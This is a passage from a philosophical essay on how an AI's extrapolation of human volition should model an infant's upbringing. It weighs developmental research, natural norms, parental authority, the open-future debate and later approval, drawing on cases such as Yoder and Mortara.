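| Is it wrong to keep far more than your share? | Local norms, with some shared reactions | Partly |
| Do grown children owe their parents obedience? | Beliefs about consequences, and the weight people give to family and independence | Doubtful |
| Which religion, if any, is right for me? | Beliefs nobody knows how to settle, and loyalty to people and rituals | Probably not |
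| What should I do with my life? | Skills, attachments and ideals | Probably not |

There is good evidence that societies agree on some broad moral judgements. In 2019 Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives and returning favours. Where the records included a moral judgement of these behaviours, it was almost always favourable. But societies that approve of helping relatives may still differ on whether third cousins count.

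Agreement is most secure about pain. *Positive Alignment* mentions the old idea that relieving pain is a more immediate and universal concern than living well. But people who agree that pain is bad can still disagree about when it is worth causing. Many Jewish and Muslim parents have their infant sons circumcised, and many other people think nobody should do this to a child who can't consent. Both sides would rather the boy felt no pain, but they disagree about what belonging to a religious community is worth, and much of that disagreement usually comes from their own upbringings.

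The adults an infant could become may well agree on what nobody should do to it, but they are much less likely to agree on what it should believe. Yudkowsky's rules for acting on a volition suit this uneven agreement fairly well. He thinks preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about, and that wishes from a distant, barely understandable future self should count more as warnings than as instructions. If those future selves value cheesecake for reasons nobody today can follow, that is no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying it.

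Religion is harder to classify, because part of the disagreement may be factual. If there is a God, and full knowledge includes that fact, idealised adults from every upbringing would presumably accept it, as the two villagers accepted the truth about the well. Yudkowsky imagines a group of cautious religious terrorists who are building an AI and want to avoid a terrible mistake. They advise extrapolating all of humanity far enough into the future for everyone to accept Islam. An atheist could recommend the same procedure, expecting everyone to give up religion. Because each expects the procedure to favour their own view, their agreement on it is little evidence that they would agree on the result. Even if the question of God were settled, people would still be attached to the songs, festivals and graves of the religion they grew up in.

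*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, another forum post, makes the same point about ways of life with the example of a hunter-gatherer who wants to kill many animals and win the best partner in his clan. In other circumstances he might have been a vegetarian mathematician who cared only about understanding reality. He would get what he wanted in either life, and the post concludes that there is no set of values he "really" wants.

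One reply in the comments is that CEV would depend on what the mathematician thinks the hunter should want, not on what the mathematician wants now, and a sensible mathematician might tell the hunter to go on hunting. This is a good reply for someone who is already a hunter. But an infant doesn't yet have a way of life for the mathematician to respect, and a mathematician and a hunter who both looked back at the same infant might each recommend their own way of life.

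Another commenter says that values which depend on circumstances are still a matter of fact, only a more complicated one. A true rule could state what the person would want in each set of circumstances, and different idealised adults might agree on the whole rule. They could agree, for example, that an infant who grows up among hunters should hunt, and that one who grows up near a university should study if it likes. But the extrapolator would still have to decide where the infant grows up before applying the rule.

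## Is any one upbringing the privileged one?

Choosing which upbringing to assume for the infant would be easier if one had a better claim than the others. The five obvious candidates are no upbringing at all, normal human development, the upbringing the infant's own family would give it, the best upbringing by some independent standard, and the upbringing that keeps the most options open.

A candidate has to pass three tests to be much use. It has to pick out one path, or at least a few paths that give the same answer to questions such as whether grown children owe their parents obedience. It has to be statable without assuming an answer to those questions, because otherwise the extrapolator has put the answer in at the start. And there has to be a reason to apply it to this infant. An extrapolator could assume that every infant grows up in Antigonish, the Canadian town where researchers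 tested children's sense of fairness. That assumption is fairly definite and can be stated without a view on obedience, but it fails the third test for an infant in Lagos, who has no connection with Antigonish.

### No upbringing at all

Herodotus says that the Egyptian king Psammetichus wanted to know which people was the oldest, so he gave two newborns to a shepherd and ordered that nobody speak in their hearing. After two years the children said "bekos", the Phrygian word for bread, and the king concluded that the Phrygians were older than the Egyptians. The story is probably a legend, but it assumes, as people are still tempted to, that a child whom nobody influences will show what it is really like. If that were true, an extrapolator could leave out family, school and religion, and treat whatever developed as the infant's own will.

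Research on the brain gives a reason to doubt it. Greenough, Black and Wallace (1987), in *Experience and Brain Development*, reviewed mostly animal studies and distinguished two ways a growing brain takes in information. Experience-expectant development relies on input that almost every member of the species gets, such as the sight of edges between light and dark. The brain forms more connections between nerve cells than it will keep, and the activity the input causes determines which survive. Experience-dependent development records what is particular to one individual's life, such as the layout of its surroundings or the words it hears. It seems to work mainly by forming new connections when there is something to record.

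The best evidence for the experience-expectant kind comes from vision. When a kitten first opens its eyes, somewhat less than half of the cells in its primary visual cortex respond selectively to the angle or direction of movement of what it sees. After several weeks in normal light, virtually all of them respond to angle. In a kitten that sees no patterns, the cells gradually lose this ability, and the longer the deprivation lasts, the less they recover. Cats raised under a strobe light, where they saw only a series of still pictures, had far fewer cells that responded to movement. If one eye stays closed during an early period, connections from the open eye keep cortical territory that the closed eye would normally have shared.

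So removing the normal input produced a different brain, usually one that worked less well, and didn't reveal what a cat's brain is like before the world affects it. Something similar happened to people born with cataracts who later had surgery. For at least two weeks afterward, they could tell a square from a triangle only by counting the corners.

Kittens' eyesight is very different from human values, and Greenough and colleagues caution that the two processes probably overlap. But the distinction helps with language, which is closer to the question. An infant has to be exposed to a language to learn to speak or sign, and nearly every infant is, but nothing in its brain requires that language to be French. Psammetichus's method would more likely have left the two children unable to talk than speaking the original language of mankind.

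### Infants who got very little care

The strongest evidence about care comes from Romania, where many abandoned children lived in state institutions. Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah started the Bucharest Early Intervention Project there in 2001. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* reports that in institutions of this kind, each carer often looks after many children, the day follows a rigid schedule, and children spend long periods alone.

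*Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how researchers recruited 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from six institutions, leaving out any with genetic syndromes, fetal alcohol syndrome or an unusually large or small head. The researchers drew names from a hat to place half of the children with foster families they had found and trained, while the other half stayed in the care they already had. They also followed 72 children of the same age who had always lived with their biological families.

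Because the children who left were chosen at random, the two institutional groups should have been alike at the start, apart from chance differences. Nelson and colleagues reported the children's average IQ scores in 2007.

| Group | IQ at 42 months | IQ at 54 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in institutional care | 77.1 | 73.3 |
| Moved to foster care | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| Always lived with their own family | 103.4 | 109.3 |

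Foster care raised scores by about eight points, roughly half a standard deviation, but the children still scored far below those who had never lived in an institution. The difference in attachment was larger. At 42 months, about half of the foster children were securely attached, meaning that they sought comfort from a particular carer and settled when they got it. Fewer than one in five of the children who stayed in institutions were securely attached.

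Some benefits of foster care lasted, such as lower irritability at 16 (*Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*). But *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* reports that at an average age of 22.6, the people who had gone to foster families had a higher body mass index and larger waists than those who had stayed in institutions.

The trial has some weaknesses. *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment*, a survey of the evidence, rated each of six reports from the project as raising some concerns about bias. Only 89 of the original 136 children took a language test at about 18, according to *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability*. The two groups also didn't remain in sharply different conditions, because many children left the institutions and the researchers had a policy of not interfering. By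 about age 12, children in the two groups had spent anywhere from 4% to 100% of their lives in an institution, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*. These moves probably made the groups more alike, so the results may understate how much a whole childhood in an institution differs from one in a family.

None of these measures captures values, but an adult whose reasoning and trust in others have suffered from neglect is an odd choice to represent what the infant would want. Even the institutions provided some upbringing, with staff, mealtimes, punishments and a language. An infant with no upbringing at all would die within days, so an extrapolator who wants to assume "none" must instead choose among many very poor upbringings.

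Since nobody has to live through an imagined childhood, the extrapolator could invent a carer who is endlessly attentive and has no opinions. This carer would still have to speak some language and do something when the child bit another child, refused to share or asked where its dead grandmother had gone. A child learns what is right partly from such moments, and silence about the grandmother would also teach it something.

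### Normal human development

The Romanian children lacked something that infants nearly everywhere get. Perhaps the extrapolator should assume whatever belongs to a normal human childhood and add as little as possible.

The philosophers Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot gave an account of what "normal" could mean here. Thompson pointed out in 1995 that a sentence such as "the bobcat has two to four cubs in spring" describes the form of life that bobcats have, rather than every bobcat or the average one. It would still be true if most bobcats died before they could breed. We use such sentences to judge that something has gone wrong with a particular bobcat.

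Foot developed this into a theory of ethics in *Natural Goodness* (2001). In her view, a wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt is defective as a wolf, because wolves live by hunting together. A typical feature counts only if it plays a part in how the species lives. Blue tits have a blue patch on the head, but if the patch plays no such part, a blue tit without one has nothing wrong with it. A peacock without a bright tail is defective, because he needs it to find a mate. Humans need many more things, including the ability to learn a language, follow a story and rely on each other's promises.

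This gives a good reason to apply the standard to any infant, since every infant is a human being and has already started to develop as one. It also deals with Yudkowsky's worry about super-infants. An infant who never learned to speak or to trust anyone would have missed something human beings need, even if it had no wish for it at six months. So an extrapolator who assumes that Ana will learn a language is not imposing a foreign ideal on her.

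But people speak particular languages, so someone has to choose Ana's. Morality raises the same problem. The results of House and colleagues suggest that a normal human childhood includes growing up under some set of local norms. Natural norms would then require the extrapolator to give Ana a particular culture, but wouldn't determine which one.

The standard also stays neutral only while it is general. People in many societies have raided their neighbours and preferred sons to daughters, and it isn't obvious why the description should include "human beings hunt together" but not "human beings raid their neighbours". Foot could reasonably answer that raiding doesn't serve human good, but that answer uses a view of human good to select the facts, so the facts can't then settle a dispute about human good.

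A deaf infant whose deaf parents sign to her is developing normally if the norm is that human children learn a language, but not if the norm is that they hear. Under the second norm, the extrapolator might imagine an upbringing in which surgeons give her hearing. Many deaf parents would see choosing that norm as taking a side against their way of life. Foot allowed that a person who chooses not to have children needn't be defective, although reproduction is part of the human form of life, because human good is more varied than the good of plants and animals. She was surely right, but her point implies that natural norms don't settle most of the matters on which Ana's volition is in doubt.

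### The upbringing the infant's own family would give

The upbringing Ana's own family would give her is much more definite than a generic human childhood, because an extrapolator can ask what language her parents speak and what they believe. The instruction "assume whatever her parents would do" also doesn't require the extrapolator to take a position on obedience or religion. And this upbringing is clearly connected to Ana, who has probably already learned to prefer her mother's voice.

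In *Critical Reflection and the Limits of Parental Authority*, Dietrich gives three reasons for leaving upbringing mostly to parents in modern liberal societies. Raising a child is an important part of many people's lives, and they couldn't identify with the task if they had to hide their convictions. Parents usually love their children and know them well. A free society also has to accept that its members hold different views of how to live, so the state shouldn't impose one kind of education on everyone.

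These are strong reasons for letting parents raise their own children, but only some of them apply to an imagined childhood. Modelling how a daughter would have turned out in another home doesn't take her away from her parents or make them hide their faith from her. The parents' love and knowledge still matter, because they make it more likely that the upbringing they would give suits the child. Respect for different ways of life also matters if an AI will act on the results, since an AI that assumed secular childhoods for devout parents' children would soon have very few devout volitions to take into account.

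The upbringing a child gets depends heavily on luck. It would be strange to say that Jack Yufe's true volition was Jewish and Oskar Stöhr's Catholic because of how their parents divided the twins. The sister who got lost in South Korea raises a similar problem, because an extrapolator who modelled her at twelve months would have predicted a Korean childhood, which she didn't get. If an accident can change which family counts, the extrapolator has to decide whether to assume the upbringing that was likely, the one that happened, or one in which nobody got lost.

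Some families are also cruel. If the extrapolator assumes the upbringing the parents would give, for some infants it has to assume years of beatings and treat the frightened or hardened adult who results as entitled to speak for the infant. That adult might say the beatings did no harm, which raises the separate question of how much later approval counts.

Hardly anyone would object to excluding the worst upbringings, but doing so requires a standard from outside the family, and people disagree about that standard in less extreme cases. Sweden banned parents from hitting their children in 1979, but in many other countries people still think of smacking as ordinary discipline. Some would say that a parent who never smacks a child is neglecting a duty. An extrapolator who removes smacking from the assumed childhood is taking a side in this disagreement.

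### When the AI changes the family

An AI whose acts alter the childhood it is trying to predict may find several right answers, or none. Let *a* be what the AI does, *u*(*a*) the upbringing that the infant's family then gives, and *V* the volition that results from that upbringing. If the AI acts on the infant's volition by some rule *A*, it needs an action that fits the volition it brings about:

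a = A(V(u(a)))

Suppose Ana's parents live in a fishing village, and the AI can either keep the village going or help everyone move to the city. Suppose also that children become attached to wherever they grow up. Ana will then want the village kept if the AI keeps it going, and want to stay in the city if the AI helps everyone move there. Either action matches the volition it creates, so the AI can't choose between them by assuming the upbringing her family would give.

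Now suppose children long for whatever they didn't have. Ana would want the city if she grew up in the village, and the village if she grew up in the city. Whichever upbringing the AI chose for her, the resulting volition would favor the other, so the AI would keep switching between them.

The extrapolator could avoid this circularity by assuming the upbringing Ana would have had if nobody had built the AI. That childhood is fairly definite, though hard to forecast, but Ana won't have it. It might include an illness that the AI has already cured or a war that it has prevented, and it is hard to see why her volition should depend on a war that never takes place. The extrapolator could remove only the war and the illness, but then it would again be editing the family's upbringing according to its own judgment of what is good for children.

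### The best upbringing by an independent standard

Since even the family's upbringing needs correcting, the extrapolator might openly adopt a standard and assume the upbringing that best meets it. A detailed enough standard would pick out one upbringing. A missionary might choose the childhood most likely to produce a faithful Christian, and a utilitarian the one most likely to produce someone who does the most good. But each has assumed the values in dispute. The extrapolation also has little left to find out, because if the missionary is right about what Ana ought to want, he doesn't need to model her growing up to learn it.

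A more modest standard would use only things that are good for Ana whatever she comes to value. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described primary goods as things that a rational person would want whatever else they wanted. Society distributes some of them, including rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. It has less direct control over others, such as health and intelligence. Rawls used the social ones to compare how well people do under different institutions. He didn't propose them as a guide to raising children, but they extend naturally to it. *Taking Precautions*, a law article, makes a similar point about parents, who have to decide what to provide before they know what their children will need or want. According to the article, goods that will be useful in any possible future are easy decisions, as are goods that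 are often useful and never harmful, but parents can't limit themselves to these goods.

The extrapolator can't either. Very many upbringings, both devout and secular, would give Ana good health, a decent education and enough self-respect. When two upbringings provide different amounts of each good, the extrapolator needs weights to compare them. Suppose, with invented scores out of ten, that a farm childhood in a close religious community gets 9 for self-respect and 4 for income and opportunity, while a city childhood gets 6 and 9.

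| Weight on self-respect | Farm | City |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Three quarters | 7.75 | 6.75 |

The city wins with equal weights, but the farm wins if self-respect gets three quarters of the weight. People who disagree about how Ana should live will probably disagree about the weights for the same reasons.

Some critics doubt that the goods are neutral. In 1973 the philosopher Adina Schwartz pointed out that someone might think that having more than a modest amount of wealth makes people worse. That person would deny that everyone has reason to want a larger income, whatever else they want. Rawls had already noted that nobody has to accept more than they wish to have. This reply works fairly well for an adult, who can give the money away. But an infant who grows up rich acquires a rich person's tastes and friends before she can refuse anything, and by the time she is old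 enough to give the money away, she may well not want to.

Rawls later justified his list more narrowly, as the goods people need in order to be free and equal citizens. This explains the list but makes it less useful here, because many parents don't think of their children mainly as future citizens of a liberal state. An extrapolator working for all living humans would need a justification for treating them that way.

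### The upbringing that keeps the most options open

If nobody can say in advance what is good for Ana, perhaps the fairest course is to assume the childhood that leaves her most able to decide for herself. Joel Feinberg defended this idea in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). Millum sets out the argument and then argues against it in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*.

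Feinberg noticed that adults can violate some of a child's rights, such as the right to choose a religion, before the child is old enough to use them. Someone who cut off a two-month-old's legs, for example, would violate its right to walk down the public pavement later on. Feinberg called these "rights-in-trust", which other people have to keep safe until the child can use them, as a trustee looks after an inheritance. He concluded that a child should reach adulthood with as many open options as possible, and that education should leave the child able to choose the life that best suits its talents and settled character.

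Feinberg discussed the U.S. Supreme Court case *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), which *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) also treats as a test of that right. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish fathers took Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller, both 15, and Vernon Yutzy, 14, out of school after the eighth grade. The Amish are a Christian group whose faith requires them to live apart from the modern world, mostly by farming. A county court fined each father five dollars. The fathers argued that high school would teach their children to compete and to seek worldly success, and would take them out of the community just when they needed to learn farm work and prepare for baptism.

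The Supreme Court decided for the fathers. Chief Justice Warren Burger considered the argument that the exemption might stop the children from choosing intelligently between the Amish life and the outside world. He replied that if the state forced two more years of high school on them, it would "in large measure influence, if not determine, the religious future of the child". By this reasoning, more schooling is not the neutral option, and an extrapolator that imagined two extra years of high school for an Amish infant would also be steering her.

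The judges who wrote separately were more interested in what the children might want. Justice Byron White agreed with the result but thought it a close question. Many Amish children would wish to stay, he wrote, but others might wish to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers, and the state had a legitimate interest in preparing them to do so. Justice William Douglas wanted to hear from the children themselves. Frieda had testified that she left school because of her own religious beliefs, so he joined the judgment about her father. He dissented in the cases of the other two children, who hadn't testified. Douglas's solution works for a fifteen-year-old, but an infant can't testify. If the extrapolator questions the adult it has imagined instead, the answer will depend on whether that adult went to high school.

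Feinberg thought that an education which fits a child for only one way of life closes the others for good. The evidence in the case suggests that an Amish childhood left other ways of life more open than that. Douglas cited a study that found 30% of the members of one Pennsylvania church had left, and reports of up to 50% elsewhere. Leaving is still harder for someone with only eight years of schooling, and someone who leaves at twenty has probably missed the chance to become a ballet dancer.

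### Why options can't settle it

The best-known objection, made by the philosopher Claudia Mills in *The child's right to an open future?* (2003), is that no upbringing is neutral between options, because whatever parents do for a child makes some lives easier for it and others harder. A child who starts the violin at four and practises every day may become a concert violinist. A child who tries a different instrument each term probably can't, but she may find out that she prefers the drums, a chance the first child doesn't get.

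Some upbringings leave more options open than others, even if none leaves all of them open. Dietrich accepts this in *Liberalism, Neutrality, and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, but denies that offering more options makes an upbringing neutral. Modern majority culture offers young adults many more options than the Amish do, but an Amish upbringing offers some that the wider society doesn't. Someone who joins a strict religious community at 25, after a secular childhood, may come to love it, but she can't have the life of a woman who has never belonged anywhere else. Saying that the larger set is better because it is larger assumes that choosing among many lives matters more than living wholeheartedly inside one, which the Amish deny.

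The number of options an upbringing offers also depends on how finely the extrapolator divides up careers and faiths. Becoming a lawyer could be one option, or forty if each kind of law counts separately. The extrapolator can avoid this by giving more weight to important options, but then it has to decide which ones those are.

Millum's objections concern the right itself. He distinguishes a strong version, in which a child must reach adulthood with as many options as feasible, from a moderate one that requires only a reasonable range. Feinberg derives the right from the rights of adults, which protect all their permissible choices. Nothing in his argument picks out the important choices, so it supports the strong version. But the strong version has absurd results. Millum imagines a man, Graeme, whose local sect admits only people baptised as infants. The leader offers to baptise Graeme's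 daughter for free, which would add an option to her future, and Graeme refuses. The strong version implies that he has violated her rights, but hardly anyone thinks he has.

He also doubts the comparison with cutting off an infant's legs. Cutting them off would be wrong even if the infant were never going to walk, because it already has a right not to be injured. It would also take away the infant's capacity to walk, which is very different from taking away access to some particular walks.

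Millum also argues that a future duty to respect someone's autonomy doesn't create the same duty now. If the owner of a pen agrees to lend it today, it doesn't matter that they would refuse tomorrow, because we have to respect what people decide now. An infant doesn't yet make such decisions. If Millum is right, an extrapolator that serves the adult the infant might become can't claim to be respecting the infant's autonomy, though it could still claim to be looking after the infant's interests.

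A further difficulty is that keeping Ana's options open governs what she will be able to do, while the extrapolator needs to know what she will want. Millum observes that adults' rights don't forbid other people from influencing their preferences by fair means, so a right built from those rights can't forbid parents from influencing a child's. Two upbringings could leave Ana with identical qualifications, savings and freedom to leave, yet one could make her devout and the other indifferent to religion. Feinberg did once imagine a state that exposes the child to the largest and most random assortment of influences possible, which is closer to mixing many upbringings than to choosing one. His discussion of how a child can determine itself is about more than options.

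Later defenders have mostly settled for the moderate version. Mianna Lotz's *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006) replies to Mills. According to Millum, Lotz concludes that parents should help to provide a range of feasible and valuable options, and should develop the child's ability to find information and think critically. Other defenders base the right on authenticity instead of autonomy, hoping that even people who don't prize independent choice will care whether a person's life is truly their own. Their examples include ultra-Orthodox Jewish sons whose secular schooling stops at elementary level.

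The moderate version of the right to an open future is more believable, but it no longer picks out one upbringing, and deciding which options are valuable requires some view of value. In *No right to an open future*, Millum (2025) argues that there is no compelling case for a distinctive right of this kind, because the child's interests or some other uncontroversial right would support any justified claim made in its name just as well.

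### What remains is a floor

None of the five candidates picks out a single upbringing that passes all three tests, but most rule some upbringings out, and they largely agree on which. An infant needs food, protection from violence, some language, and a carer who stays long enough for the infant to become attached. The Romanian results support this list, natural norms require these things, primary goods depend on them, and an adult who grew up without them will have fewer options. Dietrich's point about parents' love and knowledge also supports the list, because that reason for trusting parents doesn't apply where they neglect the child.

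An extrapolator that adopts this minimum standard doesn't assume any upbringing that falls below it and doesn't rank the others. The standard is neutral enough, because people who disagree about religion and obedience mostly accept it. Every infant needs these things, which is a reason to apply the standard to any infant.

How adding a possible childhood affects an infant's extrapolated volition depends on the question. Suppose the extrapolator adds a fourth possible childhood for Ana, in a bad institution, and considers two questions. The figures are again invented.

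| Chance that Ana says yes | Upbringing 1 | Upbringing 2 | Upbringing 3 | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does she want close, lasting relationships? | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Do grown children owe their parents obedience? | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Excluding the institutional upbringing cuts the range on relationships from 0.35 to 0.02, so the choice among the other three barely matters on that question. The range on obedience stays at 0.6. A floor excludes upbringings that nearly everybody rejects, but disputes about obedience are mostly between people who would all reject those upbringings.

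The extrapolator could try to raise the minimum standard for an upbringing so that fewer qualify. The most promising requirement to add is that the child become able to reconsider their own convictions. Dietrich argues that this ability is valuable to the children of religious and secular parents alike, which is meant to justify the requirement even to people who don't admire independence. A devout person, like anyone else, can have doubts to deal with or a life plan to correct.

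His requirements are mild. Parents may teach that God created the species separately, but mustn't deny their children access to Darwin's theory. They may say that divorce is a grave sin, but not that women have no legal right to it. They may warn of divine punishment, as long as they don't terrify a child so badly that it can't act on its own considered judgement. He thinks the vast majority of religious families already meet these requirements, so the state would rarely need to step in.

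Dietrich concedes that some religious communities will find even this a heavy burden, because it requires presenting views that contradict scripture. An extrapolator has more freedom than a state, since it can imagine a childhood that includes learning about evolution without inspecting anyone's home. But if the extrapolated adults then vote on what the AI should do, the parents have as much reason to object as they would to home inspections.

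It is hard to say in general how high the minimum standard for an upbringing can be before it favours some upbringings over others. In *Yoder*, the Amish accepted eight years of school, because children need to read the Bible and deal with their neighbours. Wisconsin required school until 16, so the two sides disagreed over only one or two years.

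## Can the grown person's later approval settle the matter?

We can't ask an infant whether she would like eight years of school or ten, but we can ask her when she is thirty. Many parents justify what they do by appeal to later approval, the grown person's endorsement of the upbringing that formed them. They expect that a girl who cries through her violin lessons will be grateful for them later. An extrapolator doesn't need to wait, because it can imagine each adult Ana might become and check whether that adult is glad of the childhood it assumed for her. It could then use later approval to choose an upbringing without taking a view on religion or obedience.

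### A bet on the child's gratitude

In *Paternalism* (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin asked when it is right to restrict people's freedom for their own good. John Stuart Mill had ruled this out for competent adults but allowed it for children. Dworkin explained the exception by noting that children lack some of the abilities needed for rational decisions. They find it very hard to put off a pleasure, for example, and a bad choice can harm them permanently, so parents have a duty to interfere. He also put a moral limit on this duty. A parent who interferes is betting that the child will one day recognise the restriction as wise. Dworkin called this expected approval "future-oriented consent".

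The wager on later approval is easy to accept when a mother grips her son's hand beside a busy road. He will approve later because he will learn how dangerous cars are, which she already knows. For the same reason, Fred would thank someone who steered him to the right box. In both cases the later approval comes from learning something that was already true.

Dworkin was wary of stretching the idea of later approval. He compared it with the story of Odysseus, who ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore anything he said when he heard the Sirens. Unlike a child, Odysseus had consented beforehand. Some philosophers had argued that when we coerce irrational adults, we are only doing what they would do if they were fully rational, and so are not opposing their will. Dworkin saw nothing to gain from disguising interference this way. An extrapolator does nearly the same thing when it treats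 an imagined adult's gratitude as the infant's own.

An interference can be right even if the person never approves of it. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* gives the example of stopping someone from crossing an unsafe bridge, only for them to condemn us for it. Their condemnation doesn't make stopping them wrong. Likewise, a man who resents his childhood vaccinations may be mistaken about vaccines.

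Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice*, thought that people who decide for a child should choose as the child would if it were old enough to reason, and should be able to argue that it will later accept their decision. But he did not think later acceptance was enough. He imagined two adults of sound mind with different religions, and a psychological process that would convert each to the other's faith against their wishes. Both would end up sincerely accepting their new beliefs, but Rawls held that we still may not do this to them. He applied the same limit to methods of education.

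The two adults already have a faith that the process would override, but an infant doesn't, so raising her in a religion arguably overrides nothing. That difference is fair, but it also means that she has nothing with which to resist, and whoever raises her will strongly influence the person who later judges the upbringing. A parent could make winning Dworkin's wager more likely by teaching the child never to criticise her parents.

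### The boy from Bologna

Edgardo Mortara was born to Jewish parents in Bologna on 27 August 1851, when the Pope still ruled the city. He fell ill as a baby, and a Catholic servant, Anna Morisi, later said that she had secretly baptised him because she thought he was dying. The Church regarded a baptised child as a Catholic, and the law didn't allow Jews to bring up a Catholic. In 1857 Bologna's inquisitor heard rumours of the baptism. Police came to the family's home on 23 June 1858, and the next evening they took Edgardo, aged six, from his father's arms.

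He grew up in Church institutions in Rome, where Pope Pius IX became very attached to him. People in Europe and America protested, and Napoleon III of France was among those who demanded the boy's return, but the Pope refused. Edgardo entered a religious order as a novice at 16, according to the National Catholic Register's *Was a Memoir of a Jewish Boy ‘Kidnapped’ by the Pope Doctored?*, and became a priest at 21. He died in Belgium in 1940.

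Mortara approved of what the Pope had done and said so for decades. *The Enduring Controversy over the Mortara Case*, by the historian David Kertzer (2019), quotes several of his statements. In 1871, at 19, he wrote to thank Pius IX for freeing him from "the insanities of the Synagogue". In a sermon in Venice in 1897, he said that he had "studied my religion and the others" and would give his life to swear that only the Catholic religion was true. He also firmly denied that the Church had taught him to curse his parents, and said he had always been devoted to them.

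People still use his approval to defend the Pope. In a 2018 review of an English edition of his memoir in the magazine *First Things*, the Dominican theologian Romanus Cessario argued that Pius IX had acted rightly. The Pope's decision seems to pass Dworkin's test.

Some of Mortara's approval rested on things that didn't happen. He told a Philadelphia newspaper that he had learned of his baptism before the police came and had wanted to leave home for a Catholic education. Kertzer checked this against testimony from the inquisitor's 1860 trial for kidnapping. The inquisitor himself testified that the parents first heard of the baptism when the police arrived. Mortara also said that the Pope had first offered to place him in a Catholic boarding school in Bologna, where his parents could visit, but this too was an invention.

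But correcting his memories probably wouldn't have changed his mind. Kertzer (2018), in *The Doctored ‘Memoir’ of a Jewish Boy Kidnapped by the Vatican*, compared the published memoir with the Spanish original that Mortara wrote in 1888. In the original, Mortara wrote that because his parents did not consent, the Pope had to order a "violent kidnapping", which the published translation changed to "sequestration". The translation also left out his descriptions of Judaism as false, absurd and ridiculous. So Mortara knew that the Church had taken him by force and without his parents' agreement, and he thought the Pope was right to do it, but he was judging by standards that he had learned because he was taken.

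If the police had never taken Edgardo from his family, he would probably have remained a Jew, and he would hardly have wished for a childhood in Rome. The best available evidence is his brothers, who did remain Jews. In 1908 he was still asking Catholics to pray for them.

Morisi baptised Mortara as an infant, but he was six when the police took him, and by then he had a language, brothers and sisters, and some religious habits. His mother reported that he promised her in Rome to keep saying the Shema, the central Jewish prayer, while Catholic newspapers reported that he begged to stay. If his mother was right, the adult Mortara who approved was overruling his own objection as a child. An infant taken at six months would have made no such objection, and she might well approve more completely as an adult because she would not remember another home. Her fuller approval would be a poor reason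 to think that taking an infant is more justified.

His case suggests that an adult's approval is weak evidence about an upbringing, and that disapproval is stronger. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of adults approve of their upbringing if it was good and 80% approve even if it was bad, because most people become attached to the life they have. Bayes's rule then gives

approval: 0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.2 times the odds that the upbringing was good

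disapproval: 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4 times the odds that it was bad

If the imagined adult condemns the childhood assumed for her, that is therefore some reason to drop it from the extrapolation, but her approval is only very weak evidence for keeping it.

### Harman and the deaf baby

Elizabeth Harman (2009) argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* that later approval can mislead even when it is entirely reasonable, not only when something has gone wrong with the person who approves, such as false memories or indoctrination.

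She imagines parents whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. The doctors offer a cochlear implant, which surgeons place in the ear. It wouldn't give Stevie perfect hearing, but he would learn to speak and live easily among hearing people. The parents would rather not put him through surgery. They also have deaf friends who are happy, whose deafness influenced their personalities and friendships, and who don't wish a doctor had cured them as babies. If the parents refuse the implant, Stevie will probably grow up like these friends. They will love him as he is, and he will be glad they left him deaf. So they conclude they shouldn't cure him.

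Similar reasoning often works. Harman once had to choose between working on her paper and going to a film. She expected to be glad the next day if she worked, and rightly took that as a reason to work. To find out what separates the two cases, she states a principle that seems to lie behind both. Roughly, you should have a preference now if you reasonably expect to have it later, it will be reasonable then, and you won't know less or judge worse at that point.

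Extrapolated volition similarly treats the wishes of a wiser future self as a guide to what someone wants now. Harman argues that the principle is false. By Stevie's twentieth birthday, his parents needn't have learned anything new about deafness, but they love someone whose particular character depends on his deafness. It is then reasonable for them to prefer that he exists as he is, even if they believe that a hearing life would have gone better. When he is a baby, this character doesn't exist yet, so nobody can love him for it. The parents' later preference is reasonable when they have it, but it gives them no reason to refuse the implant when he is a baby.

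Harman assumes that being deaf is worse than hearing, because it limits a person's life in ways that deaf culture doesn't make up for. Many deaf people reject this, and she grants that it is controversial. Her objection to the parents' reasoning doesn't depend on this assumption. Their argument relies only on the fact that deafness forms a person's character, not on whether a deaf life is better or worse than a hearing one. The same argument would support almost anything that changes someone deeply and lets them be happy afterwards.

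If the parents choose the implant instead, they will love a hearing Stevie, and he will be glad to hear. Harman also rejects the argument that the parents can't go wrong because they will be glad either way, using the example of a fourteen-year-old girl deciding whether to have a child. Whether the girl has a child now or a different child later, she will love that child and be glad she had it. Harman thinks it would still be unreasonable to have a child at fourteen, because the girl's life will go so much better if she waits.

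Harman thinks later gladness usually indicates that a choice was good, but she lists several things that can defeat this inference. The gladness might be unreasonable, or it might come from misleading evidence, love of someone, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Mortara's approval has at least three of these defects, because he misremembered what happened, loved the Pope, and couldn't identify with a Jewish merchant's son.

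People who are glad about their upbringing are usually glad partly because of the attachments it led to. Ana, who is devout, loves her husband, whom she met at church, and her children, who wouldn't exist if she had grown up elsewhere. Asked whether she would have preferred a secular childhood, she thinks of losing them and says no. Her answer is sensible given the life she has, but it doesn't settle which life an extrapolator should imagine for an infant who has no husband or children yet.

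### Wallace on what we can't regret

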